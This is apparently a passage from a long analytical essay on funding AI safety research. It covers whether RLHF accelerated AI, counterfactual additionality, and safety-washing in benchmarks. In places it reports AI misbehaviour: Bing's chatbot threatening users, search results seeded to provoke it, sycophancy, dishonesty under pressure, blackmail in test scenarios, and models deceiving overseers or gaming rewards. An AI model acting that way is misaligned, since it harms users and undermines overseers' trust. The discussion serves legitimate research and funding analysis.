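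It could matter just as much whether the money was additional or would have been spent soon anyway. Christiano said that ChatGPT had a large impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. If progress depended only on total spending so far, which is a simplification, then $10 billion that nobody would otherwise have spent would bring every later advance forward. But if the same money simply arrived in December instead of the following March, it would speed up only the advances made between those months, unless it attracted further money.

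The first row matters most for judging alignment research. By Habryka's figures, RLHF accelerated AGI by at least four to eight weeks through ChatGPT. If Christiano's modest share were a tenth, for example, his figures would give an acceleration of one to three days.

Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress during that time by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they are guesses about one person's contribution, so they can't be compared directly with the estimates for ChatGPT.

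### The Bing chatbot and other evidence on RLHF's share

Two OpenAI models allow a rough test of how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Another commenter, who had tested text-davinci-002's conversation several times and found it unimpressive, thought ChatGPT was obviously better on the day it came out. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, and because some people would also call the older model's training RLHF, since it learned from human ratings.

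In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, often called by its internal name, Sydney, soon became notorious for insulting and threatening users. Habryka saw this as new evidence. Relying on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen, he believed Microsoft had spent a few months training the chatbot with the best available alternative to RLHF and had ended up with a product that wasn't commercially viable. He predicted Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

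A commenter replied that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. The chatbot repeated itself a lot, but neither text-davinci-002 nor an early version of Google's LaMDA did, even though their developers had not used RLHF on either. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation but doubted it, and he offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's. The chatbot also read search results, which some users filled with text meant to provoke it, so it faced a kind of attack that ChatGPT did not.

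The Bing chatbot is weak evidence about RLHF, since nobody in the argument knew how Microsoft had trained it, but it is better evidence about what makes a product fail. One commenter suggested that RLHF might add only a little to a model's good answers while preventing many more of its bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely based on how bad the worst answers are. If so, Christiano could be right about the average quality of answers and Habryka about the commercial value of RLHF.

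### How the assumptions have held up

Later events gave each position some support. GPT-4's exam scores are consistent with Christiano's view that the underlying model, rather than RLHF, supplied most of the ability. The success of direct preference optimisation also shows that developers didn't need reinforcement learning itself. But they kept paying for preference data when they could have stopped at supervised training, which suggests that the data was worth more to them than Christiano's "nearly as well" implies. He had, however, expected RLHF to become more important over time.

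Christiano was right that another shock was close. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions an exam that OpenAI ran on a version of GPT-4 from 16 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March. But a better model might not have been enough to persuade investors. According to Hao, researchers at Google and Meta had asked for more resources for large language models after GPT-3, and their leaders had refused or shown no interest. Google's leaders changed course only after ChatGPT alarmed them and they declared a "code red". Chinese companies and investors also waited for proof that they could earn their money back. GPT-4 could have had the same effect as ChatGPT, because it would have been a much bigger surprise than GPT-3, but GPT-3 shows that executives could ignore an impressive model available mainly to developers.

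Habryka seems to have been right about where the money would go. Google merged its two AI laboratories to build Gemini, and Meta put its full resources into generative AI. Both were building general-purpose models to compete with OpenAI's, as he had feared. Any agreement to slow down becomes harder to reach as the number of serious competitors grows.

Neither man's figures for ChatGPT included the reuse of RLHF's methods in reasoning models. Christiano had written that RLHF only made AI more useful and did not seem to increase the kinds of capability that bear directly on risk. This was a reasonable description of chatbot training in early 2023, but it doesn't fit reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, which makes models better at AI research. So even a funder who accepts Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT should probably raise it to account for this reuse.

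### Whether acceleration is always a cost

Christiano also questioned whether a few weeks of acceleration did much harm. He argued that if researchers avoid making models useful, people will underestimate what the models can do, and progress will slow for a while, then speed up abruptly when they discover their mistake. For a similar reason, he would much rather that the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because at the lower figure spending could still increase very quickly. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones and can catch those systems deceiving their overseers or exploiting their rewards, so he considers time gained early less valuable than time lost later. In his view, these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

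A small model makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose that holding back a method delays progress by D weeks, and that developers later make up a share c of the delay by moving faster. Safety researchers do e units of useful work per week in the early period and l units per week in the late one. Holding back the method then changes the amount of safety work done before dangerous AI arrives by

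D·e − c·D·l = D(e − c·l)

A delay in AI capabilities helps only if the fraction of it that developers later make up is less than the value of an early week of safety work divided by the value of a late one. If a late week is worth five early ones, the benefit disappears once developers make up 20% of the delay. For example, if they make up half of a four-week delay, the world gains four early weeks but loses two late ones, a net loss worth six early weeks of safety work. If they make up a tenth, there is a net gain worth two early weeks.

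Some replies to Christiano in effect dispute that l is much larger than e. One commenter asked why a world with partly aligned superhuman AI would be better for safety research, when reckless people could use the same systems and the systems would be harder to trust. The commenter thought it would be better if everyone simply decided not to rush. Christiano's case also depends on safety researchers getting access to the advanced systems and enough time to study them. If a company goes from a harmless model to a dangerous one in a few weeks, researchers will have very little of this valuable late time.

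Habryka's main worry was that ChatGPT had drawn in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and had made regulation harder. Someone replied that giant companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a sudden run of striking AI products could increase public support for regulation. The small model leaves out both new competitors and changes in the prospects for regulation, because it assumes that an early start only makes the same race happen sooner.

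The value of c probably differs between the channels. Developers can quickly copy a training method that needs little compute. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. Reasoning models were also an abrupt advance, since a little extra training drew a large improvement out of existing models. If safety researchers had kept such a method to themselves, most of the delay could have disappeared almost as soon as someone else discovered it.

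Developers can't make up for missing data centres so fast. Some of the most important software improvements also need a lot of computation to deliver their full benefit. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older kind of network at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computation. A company that has held back its spending therefore can't recover all the lost progress just by adopting the best known methods. Christiano's argument is strongest for work that draws out what models can already do. It is weaker for work that persuades investors to pay for much larger models, and successful product research can easily do both.

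## Whether companies would have done the work anyway

Every estimate of how much RLHF accelerated AI depends on a guess about what would have happened if safety researchers had not worked on it. Perhaps a product team would have built it a year later, or companies would have used a cruder method. Estimates of how much safety the researchers added depend on the same guess, so in the formula it sets the additionality of both the safety benefit (a₁) and the acceleration (a₂).

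A grant can affect when work happens, how good it is, who gets to see it and which problem it addresses, as well as whether it happens at all. If additionality meant only whether the work happens, a commercially valuable method would nearly always score zero, because someone would eventually have developed it.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his own work mainly on the grounds of timing. In the discussion that followed, he said he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped, but that doing it earlier let researchers start on the next thing. He also thought it was good to push people towards a clean method in which developers can change the reward, rather than a collection of tricks.

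A grant that requires publication can add something even when a company already has the method, because companies keep much of their work private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems. Publication also gives the method to every other developer, so it can increase both the safety benefit and the acceleration of AI development.

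Outside researchers can take a commercial technique in a direction a product team wouldn't. Redwood Research, for example, once tried to get a reward model's error rate far below what a chatbot needs.

### A method that arrives a year early

Suppose that dangerous AI will arrive in six years, and that companies would develop a certain alignment method on their own in three. If a grant shortened that to two years, people would have the method for four years before dangerous AI arrived, instead of three.

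How much of the safety benefit the grant can claim depends on how the method reduces risk. If researchers build on it, and each year of building helps equally, the grant accounts for one year in four, so a₁ is 25%. But if the method helps only by being part of the dangerous system when that system arrives, the grant adds no safety, because the method would have been there anyway. The acceleration builds up year by year in either case, as better products bring in revenue, so a₂ is 25% throughout. With the invented figures used earlier (B = 0.10, r = 40%, K = 0.02 and W = 0.002), the results are:

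| How the method reduces risk | a₁ | V |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers build on it year by year | 25% | +0.008 |
| Half in each way | 12.5% | +0.0005 |
| It only has to be there at the end | 0% | −0.007 |

A funder who expects companies to develop a method soon needs to know how people would use it if funding made it available a year earlier. Finishing early is worth very little if nobody is ready to use the result.

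The length of the head start is also hard to estimate. Christiano planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and to build a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. In amplification, people use AI assistants to help them judge harder tasks. He says both forecasts were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. If a researcher can be that wrong about his own project, a funder can't estimate very precisely what rival companies would have done. In the example, if companies would have taken five years instead of three, the grant would account for three of the four years, and V in the first row would rise from +0.008 to +0.028.

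### The consistency test

Anyone who says that companies would have developed RLHF anyway must discount its safety benefit as well as its acceleration, unless they can show that the two discounts should differ. The last row of the table is one case where they should. They can also differ in the other direction when a method has separable parts. For example, a company will collect comparisons for helpfulness because customers want a helpful model, but it may not collect data on a rare failure that no customer has noticed.

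Christiano argued that RLHF's acceleration was small partly because it was increasingly certain that someone else would have done it. Under the test, he should discount the benefit too. He treats them differently because his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially. In those years it could help researchers prepare more ambitious safety methods while earning companies almost nothing, so a₁ could be larger than a₂. This is a legitimate way to pass the test, but the argument is weaker because most of the follow-up methods didn't work well at the scale of GPT-3, as he concedes, so the early years produced less safety research than he had hoped. Those years also left OpenAI with infrastructure and experienced staff, which it later used to build products.

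Oliver Habryka, who attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, denied that someone else would certainly have done the work. He argued that in the more than two years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. If he is right, a₂ was high. But then a₁ was probably high too, and he should credit the researchers with most of whatever safety RLHF provided. He can still conclude that the work did harm if he thinks RLHF provided very little safety. That objection rests on a low B, so evidence about which failures RLHF fixes matters more to it than evidence about whether others would have done the work.

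Critics sometimes complain both that safety researchers wasted their time on work product teams would have done anyway and that they sped up AI by doing it. But the less difference the researchers made to when the work got done, the less they can have sped up AI. Both complaints can be partly true if the researchers brought RLHF forward by a year or two, but then critics also have to count the extra years of safety research. Defenders can make the opposite mistake. Habryka recalled that people who told him RLHF was no great help to commercial AI had also told him that the work might well not happen without them. If they were right that it might not, they couldn't later excuse the acceleration by saying that anyone would have done the work.

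### Who else was developing these methods

Instruction tuning has the clearest record of independent development. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google introduced FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* in September 2021, half a year before the InstructGPT paper. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they withheld every dataset of one type, such as translation, and tested the model on that type. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The training took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores, well within the means of a large company.

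The researchers said they wanted to make language models perform better without worked examples, which would "expand their reach to a broader audience". A month later, BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers organised by the AI company Hugging Face, released T0. BigScience had also trained its model on many existing datasets rewritten as prompts, to see whether this would help it with unfamiliar tasks.

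Two groups with ordinary research aims arrived at much the same idea within weeks of each other. This is strong evidence that instruction tuning didn't need safety funding, so a funder should assign low additionality to the basic technique. It is weaker evidence that InstructGPT would have been built anyway, because raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets. Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. A company that knew only this result might have given up on small models, but OpenAI's raters preferred a tuned model of 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The two teams used very different tests, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's project changed the quality and direction of the work, not just its timing.

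Neither project can show what would have happened without alignment research, because OpenAI had published its work on human feedback in 2019 and 2020, and other researchers could learn from it.

RLHF on large language models has no similar record of independent discovery. Jan Leike was at DeepMind when he worked on the 2017 paper with Christiano, and he took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Dario Amodei, who had persuaded Christiano to use real human feedback instead of simulated feedback in the first experiments, later co-founded Anthropic. Habryka said he would be more convinced that RLHF was inevitable if he saw teams that had not grown out of this circle.

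Christiano replied that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's work. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka was not persuaded. He thought Schulman, who also cared about safety, would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

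The overlap between the teams suggests that few people elsewhere were close to large-scale RLHF before ChatGPT, so the safety researchers may have brought it forward by a year or more. But the overlap doesn't show that nobody else would have done the work, because people who like a method tend to gather where others already use it, and rivals have less reason to start from scratch when they can read the results. Google and Meta were both using RLHF in their chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's release. That shows how fast companies can copy a method that has made a competitor famous, but not how soon they would have tried it on their own.

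Companies might also have skipped RLHF. Christiano thought that in the most likely world without it, cruder methods worked just as well. He also mentioned that later models might predict people's judgements well enough to make new human data unnecessary. Constitutional methods replaced some human data with model judgements.

### What companies publish by default

For current proposals, a funder can look at what companies already work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorted the papers by approach and judged how far a company's reputation, regulation and the usefulness of its products would encourage it to pursue each one.

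| Approach | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, very much |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Indirectly |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Yes, in high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Possibly, through what developers learn |
| Studying and reducing power seeking | 3 | No, it might limit them |
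| Honesty | 3 | Yes |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Hardly |
| Model organisms (models deliberately made to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Hardly |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Yes, as agents spread |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | Only by letting companies deploy riskier systems |

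Human feedback, the largest category with 31 papers, also has the most obvious commercial value. It includes both RLHF, which companies can use immediately, and debate between AI systems, which was still speculative. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that would be useful sooner, so a funder who ruled out the whole category because of its paper count would miss some neglected work. Safety evaluations may also deserve outside money because companies have an incentive to design tests that their own models will pass. An independent evaluation can therefore be worth having even if companies have already produced several.

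Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design would remain unattractive to companies. The prediction about model organisms looks wrong for Anthropic, which has since published several studies of deliberately misaligned models, though Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic might be an exception. They also expected companies to take up control research if outsiders showed that it was promising. Redwood Research did the early work, and researchers at all three companies have since worked on it too. Funders should hope for this kind of additionality, in which an outside group changes what companies work on by going first.

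*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger sample, comparing 383 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies with 795 from six American universities. The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of all company papers on generative AI, and only 6% of university ones, dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. The paper is mostly about harm from products already in use, so these gaps may not be the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk. Its definition of alignment also includes making AI systems functional and helpful, so the count doesn't separate protective work from product development.

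*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers papers at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. These included 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 9 on control and 5 on model organisms. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the project tracks, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search will have missed some links, and some of the papers may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Even so, most safety papers at these conferences now seem to come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, so one more paper on a popular topic probably adds less than it did in 2019. The small numbers for control and model organisms are harder to interpret, since much of that work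 appears on websites and forums instead.

All such counts can miss commercially useful alignment research in particular. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may hold back research that makes its systems both safer and more capable, because publishing would help competitors. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Finke (2026) tried to measure the safety share of three companies' publications in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, but one reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work. Another said that no public data could answer the question, because companies publish so little of their work on leading language models. A lack of papers on a useful method is therefore weak evidence that companies are neglecting it, and a funder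 may learn more by asking people who work there.

### What economists have found about research subsidies

Economists have long argued that companies do too little research. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained around 1960 that a company pays the whole cost of a discovery but can't keep the whole benefit, because others learn from it. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimated that research by American companies was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it.

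A company also has too little incentive to prevent its AI system from causing a catastrophe, because it would bear only part of the harm. This problem is much smaller for failures that annoy customers. Companies may still underinvest in fixing those, because rivals can copy the fixes, but a philanthropist who funded that work would be correcting an ordinary market failure that governments and investors also try to correct.

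A subsidy may replace money a company would have spent. David, Hall and Toole (2000), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed the older evidence and found that about a third of the studies reported such replacement. In many of these studies, cause and effect were hard to establish, because governments tend to fund the fields and companies that look promising anyway.

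Later researchers found ways around this problem. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used quirks in how the US National Institutes of Health ranks applications, which give some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by private companies. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used changes in defence spending and found that 10% more government-funded research in an industry led to roughly 5% more private research. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared energy start-ups that the US Department of Energy had ranked just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. A small early grant about doubled a start-up's chance of getting venture capital later, and these grants helped most when a company was short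 of money. The larger grants that followed had little effect.

The best evidence thus suggests that public money usually adds to private research. A government would count that as a success, but a funder worried about catastrophic risk has reason for concern as well, because a grant that attracts private investment to a commercially useful method increases both the method's safety benefit and how much it speeds up AI development. None of these studies concerned AI safety, and the leading AI companies, with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, are very different from Howell's cash-strapped start-ups. A small university group working on an unfashionable method is more like those start-ups.

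Funding also can't produce experienced researchers quickly. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of extra government research spending went to higher pay for existing researchers. An alignment grant may likewise draw someone away from other safety work, in which case the funder should subtract the value of the work they drop. If the grant keeps someone out of a company's product team, it may slow AI slightly. It also changes what the person can do. According to *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, a company helps its safety researchers by paying them and letting them use powerful models, but reduces the value of their work by limiting what they publish.

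### Leaving RLHF to product teams

If companies will develop RLHF anyway, safety researchers could leave it to them. One participant in an online discussion of what RLHF research had achieved argued this, though they were unsure about it. On this view, companies will naturally use human feedback to train their models to do what the companies want, and people worry about AI risk because they think this won't be enough. Safety researchers should therefore spend their limited time working out how RLHF could fail, for example because a model learns to win approval instead of doing what people want, and let capability researchers get the basic method working for their products.

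Another participant agreed with this as a general rule but had three reservations. A method could be so important for safety that it deserves attention even if others are working on it. Safety researchers might also try versions a product team would not think of, such as Redwood Research's attempt at very low error rates. And ten years earlier, people in the field had worried about how anyone could write human values into a reward function by hand. It was a kind of progress that everyone now expected companies to use human feedback, and safety researchers had helped to bring it about. On this view, companies would do the work now partly because of the early research, so their willingness to do it doesn't show that the early research was unnecessary.

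Christiano also defends such work on the grounds that it has to come before commercial demand. He says that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to considered the approach impractical. If safety researchers had waited for a product team to do this work, they would have started on the harder problems later, when AI systems were more powerful.

However, a method can have commercial value even when companies show no interest in it. Habryka recalled, while admitting he might be misremembering, that Christiano once argued that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial AI, more capability researchers would already be working on it. ChatGPT's success suggests that companies can overlook a valuable method for years. A funder who supports early work because nobody is selling it yet should still expect some acceleration if the work succeeds.

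The argument for dividing the labour is much stronger now than it was in 2017. Every major developer has people working on RLHF, and AI agents can search for better training methods for a few dollars an hour when a benchmark measures the failure they are trying to fix. Christiano's reasoning now applies better to methods that companies aren't ready to use, such as debate, or training models to give correct answers that nobody can easily check. Even this work is additional only until companies take it up. If they start building such a method into their products two years into a five-year grant, the funder will spend the other three years paying for work that is already in a company's product plan.

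## Safety-washing in benchmarks, company claims and grant proposals

Describing product work as safety work can improve a company's reputation and give a researcher access to funders who would not pay for a better chatbot. Critics call this safety-washing, which means presenting work or an organisation as reducing risk more than it does.

The word "safety-washing" comes from greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. Scholl (2022) proposed it for AI in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong. In his first example, the oil company Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and, he writes, spends little on it but many millions on television advertisements about it. His AI example was a new company that wanted to train models to use every API (an interface through which programs control one another) in the world and called this the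 "safest path to general intelligence". One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018.

People now use "safety-washing" in three ways. A safety-washed benchmark has scores that mostly track general ability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. A safety-washing company looks more careful than it is. In a safety-washed grant proposal, researchers have relabelled ordinary work to fit a funder's call. A statistician can check a benchmark without knowing anyone's motives. Checking a company means comparing its promises with its record, and to check a proposal, a funder needs some idea of what the researchers would have done without the safety money.

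Nobody has to be lying in any of these cases. Scholl thinks the most typical greenwashing involves deception, but he is sure that some of the people who put up hotel signs about reusing towels sincerely care, and he guesses that the signs do a little good. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of benchmarks, describes how safety-washing can happen innocently, because research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher often counts as safety work by default, even when the same paper from other people would be seen as ordinary capabilities research. Once a funder points out the problem, a researcher who has honestly confused usefulness with safety may change the experiments, while one who only wants the money is more likely to change the wording.

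Some people dislike the term "safety-washing" because it easily becomes an insult for people with a different approach to AI safety. Anyone can measure an oil company's emissions, they point out, but nobody knows the right approach to AI safety. A researcher who finds the arguments about extinction weak and works on hateful or biased outputs is still making AI safer. A funder can avoid much of this dispute by asking which risk a project would reduce.

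Critics of safety-washing worry that it draws talented people and money into work that does little good, makes the public and legislators too confident, and weakens companies' incentives to improve, since a company that already has a reputation for safety doesn't need to do the work to deserve it. A funder misled by a relabelled proposal overestimates B, and misleading anyone else adds to W. The critics argue mostly by analogy with greenwashing, so they give a funder little help in estimating W.

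### How to test a safety benchmark

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They began with a matrix of 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled each test's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

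Then they calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the columns along which the models differ most. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score. This single number captured about 71% of the variance in the matrix. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

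ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for opposite ones. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

Here is the method applied to five invented models, with two tests of ability and two of safety:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
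|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | −2.0 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 25 | −0.7 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.4 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 2.0 | 70 | 55 |

With only two ability tests whose scores tend to rise together, the first principal component gives each a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 0.84 in mathematics, so its capabilities score is 0.71 × (0.71 + 0.84) = 1.1. The truthfulness ranking matches the capabilities ranking except that B and C are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −30%. A company could probably raise its truthfulness score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, but it couldn't count on doing the same with jailbreak resistance.

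### What the benchmarks measured

About half of the real benchmarks tracked general ability closely. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two ability tests was 67.5%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising strong AI | 89% |
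| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, with an AI as judge | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
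| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for product-driven alignment because they measure what people like in a chatbot, which is also what RLHF trains for. Chatbot Arena tracked the capabilities score about as closely as one of the mathematics tests used to calculate that score (61.5%). Ren and colleagues conclude that laboratories can score higher on such benchmarks without making anything safer. They add that these benchmarks don't capture the alignment failures people fear if those failures would persist in more capable models.

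The results where more capable models score worse need more careful interpretation. More knowledgeable models do worse on the weapons benchmark because it rewards models for knowing less. The sycophancy result is more interesting, because more capable models agreed with users more often even though they could presumably see that the user was wrong.

The result sometimes depends on the formula used to measure calibration. The Brier score, a popular measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, against 20% for the RMS error in the table. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model,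 but across models it mostly reflects accuracy.

Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had misused BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias with ambiguous questions and includes unambiguous versions as a contrast. Google DeepMind reported improvement on the unambiguous questions as a safety result, although scores on them had a correlation of 77% with capability, compared with −37% for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and don't allege deceit. They take it as a warning that instructions from a benchmark's creators do little to stop others from misusing it.

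### Later studies

All of these figures describe openly available models from 2024 or earlier, and later researchers have tested some of the findings without repeating the whole study. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) followed the recommendation to build tests that don't just track ability. It separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87% for accuracy and −60% for honesty. None of the leading models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. A company that reported only accuracy as "truthfulness" would have been hiding a decline in honesty, knowingly or not.

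Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests of AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Their measure of capability, which combined two tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning, had a correlation of 60% with success at customer-service tasks, 8% with resistance to jailbreaks, and −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios. When they added newer models, for a total of about 40, the correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose to 34% and the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −16%. Both changes were within the margin of error, so neither figure is a sound basis for a funding strategy.

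An earlier result of theirs had already disappeared when they tested more models. With seven models, they seemed to have found a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

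Wang and colleagues also found scoring rules that reward the wrong thing. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches 100% of the unsafe records and is right 52.7% of the time. The headline score is the harmonic mean of those two percentages, which gives the program 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked safest of the 18, which may be partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

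The problems with safety benchmarks go beyond their correlation with capability. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend that designers state what a benchmark can't measure and use established risk-management methods to connect its scores to real-world events.

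### What a correlation can tell a funder

A correlation across released models depends as much on which models are included as on the benchmark. More capable models often come out later, when developers know more about safety training, so safety can rise with capability without resulting from it. In the invented example, suppose the developers of D and E, the two most capable models, add training against jailbreaks that raises D's score from 70 to 85 and E's from 55 to 90. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability rises from −30% to 70%. The benchmark now looks easy to use for safety-washing, although safety training caused the whole change. Someone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing which models to include.

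When a reader raised this objection, one of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection and may not hold for later models. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. The paper recommends rechecking benchmarks whenever developers adopt new training techniques.

The correlations are also less precise than they look. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty, and eight of the models in the study came from the same family, Qwen 1.5. Chance could easily explain the difference between 33% and 45%, though the difference between QuALITY and the jailbreak tests is far too large to be noise.

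A property can correlate with capability and still matter a lot. If the best model avoids a dangerous mistake 95% of the time and weaker ones 60%, capability clearly helps, but the remaining 5% could still be catastrophic. A high correlation suggests that the property will improve as companies build more capable models, with or without the grant. It is therefore evidence of low additionality, but much weaker evidence about B. Similarly, Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such problems to scaling and work on the ones that will remain.

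They would even count it as a success if a new technique made a safety property improve with capability, because researchers could then work on something else. RLHF may have done this for some properties. MT-Bench scores had a 64% correlation with capability among base models, which have had no chat training, and 79% among chat models. A high correlation alone can't show whether safety researchers have solved a problem or a company is relabelling its capability progress as safety.

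A low correlation with capability proves even less, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. A benchmark could test whether a model's answers contain an even number of words. The scores would probably have nothing to do with capability, but no funder should care about them. A very noisy test will also show a low correlation.

A funder can learn more about a grant proposal by comparing the same model with and without the proposed method, on both safety and capability. InstructGPT's researchers did this when they compared it with GPT-3 at equal size. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep controlling for capability. They say that earlier robustness researchers introduced measures that did so, but later researchers drifted away from them. Funders can still require the comparison in the projects they pay for.

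### When a company's image outruns its practice

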